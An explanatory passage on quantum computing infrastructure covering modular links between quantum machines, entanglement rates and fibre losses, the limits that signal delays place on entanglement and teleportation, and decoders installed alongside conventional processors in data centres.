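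A quantum chip in one refrigerator uses far less power than a supercomputer, but comparing the two can mislead because it assumes that the supercomputer has to use a slow method. Someone can quickly find a faster one, as happened with IBM's 70-qubit run.

### Links between quantum machines

If one refrigerator or trap can't hold enough qubits, builders will have to link several as modules of a larger machine. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (Xue and Covey, 2026) proposes such a machine. A link between two modules creates pairs of entangled qubits, with one qubit of each pair in each module. Every gate between the modules uses up at least one pair.

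In 2020 a group at Oxford created 182 entangled pairs a second between two ion traps, with a fidelity of 94%. In 2025 another Oxford experiment performed a two-qubit gate between traps about two metres apart, with a fidelity of 86%. A joint operation on two surface-code patches with *d* = 27 uses about 27 pairs per cycle for 27 cycles. That is about 729 pairs, which would take about four seconds to create at the 2020 rate. If each of Sharma and Lau's Toffoli gates needed one such operation, the link would have to supply over nine million pairs a second.

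Quantum links between machines get much harder to build as distance grows. Good fibre loses about 99% of photons over 100 kilometres. Ordinary links compensate with amplifiers, but an amplifier can't copy an unknown quantum state. Over 1,000 kilometres one photon in 10²⁰ gets through, so a source that sent a billion a second would deliver one about every 3,000 years. Long links therefore need repeaters, which are stations that create entanglement over short stretches and then connect the stretches.

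Entanglement also can't shorten the delay between sites. Suppose data centres in Ohio and Texas share a pair of qubits in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. If the operator in Ohio measures 0, the one in Texas will also measure 0, however far apart they are. But the operator in Ohio can't choose the result. The operator in Texas gets 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whether the operator in Ohio measures the other qubit in the same way, measures it differently or leaves it alone. The two can see that their results match only by comparing them over an ordinary link.

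Quantum teleportation is also limited by the speed of ordinary signals. It moves a qubit's state to another site by using up an entangled pair and sending two ordinary bits. The receiver can't recover the state until those bits arrive, which takes 5 milliseconds over 1,000 kilometres of fibre.

### Quantum processors in data centres

Quantum computers need ordinary chips, especially for decoding. In a recent demonstration, Quantinuum's Helios sent its error data to an Nvidia GPU while the calculation was running. At seven points in the program, the next step depended on a measurement, giving 128 possible paths. At each point, the GPU had to return a corrected result before Helios could continue.

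A superconducting machine's decoder has to be very close to it. Pappalardo and colleagues assume that the decoder responds within 10 microseconds. Light in fibre would take all of that time to reach a decoder one kilometre away and return, leaving none for decoding. A million-qubit surface-code machine would also produce about half a million measurements per microsecond, or roughly 60 gigabytes of data a second.

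Companies are already installing quantum computers alongside conventional ones. *Quantum error correction ushers quantum into the data center* (Stevens, 2026) describes Quantinuum's plan to pair its processors with CPUs and GPUs. IBM is building a quantum data centre in Poughkeepsie, New York, for its Starling quantum computer.

A quantum computer wouldn't need to be at the same site as the accelerators that run a large AI model. The AI system could send it a chemistry problem from another city, and a few milliseconds of delay would hardly matter in a calculation that takes hours.
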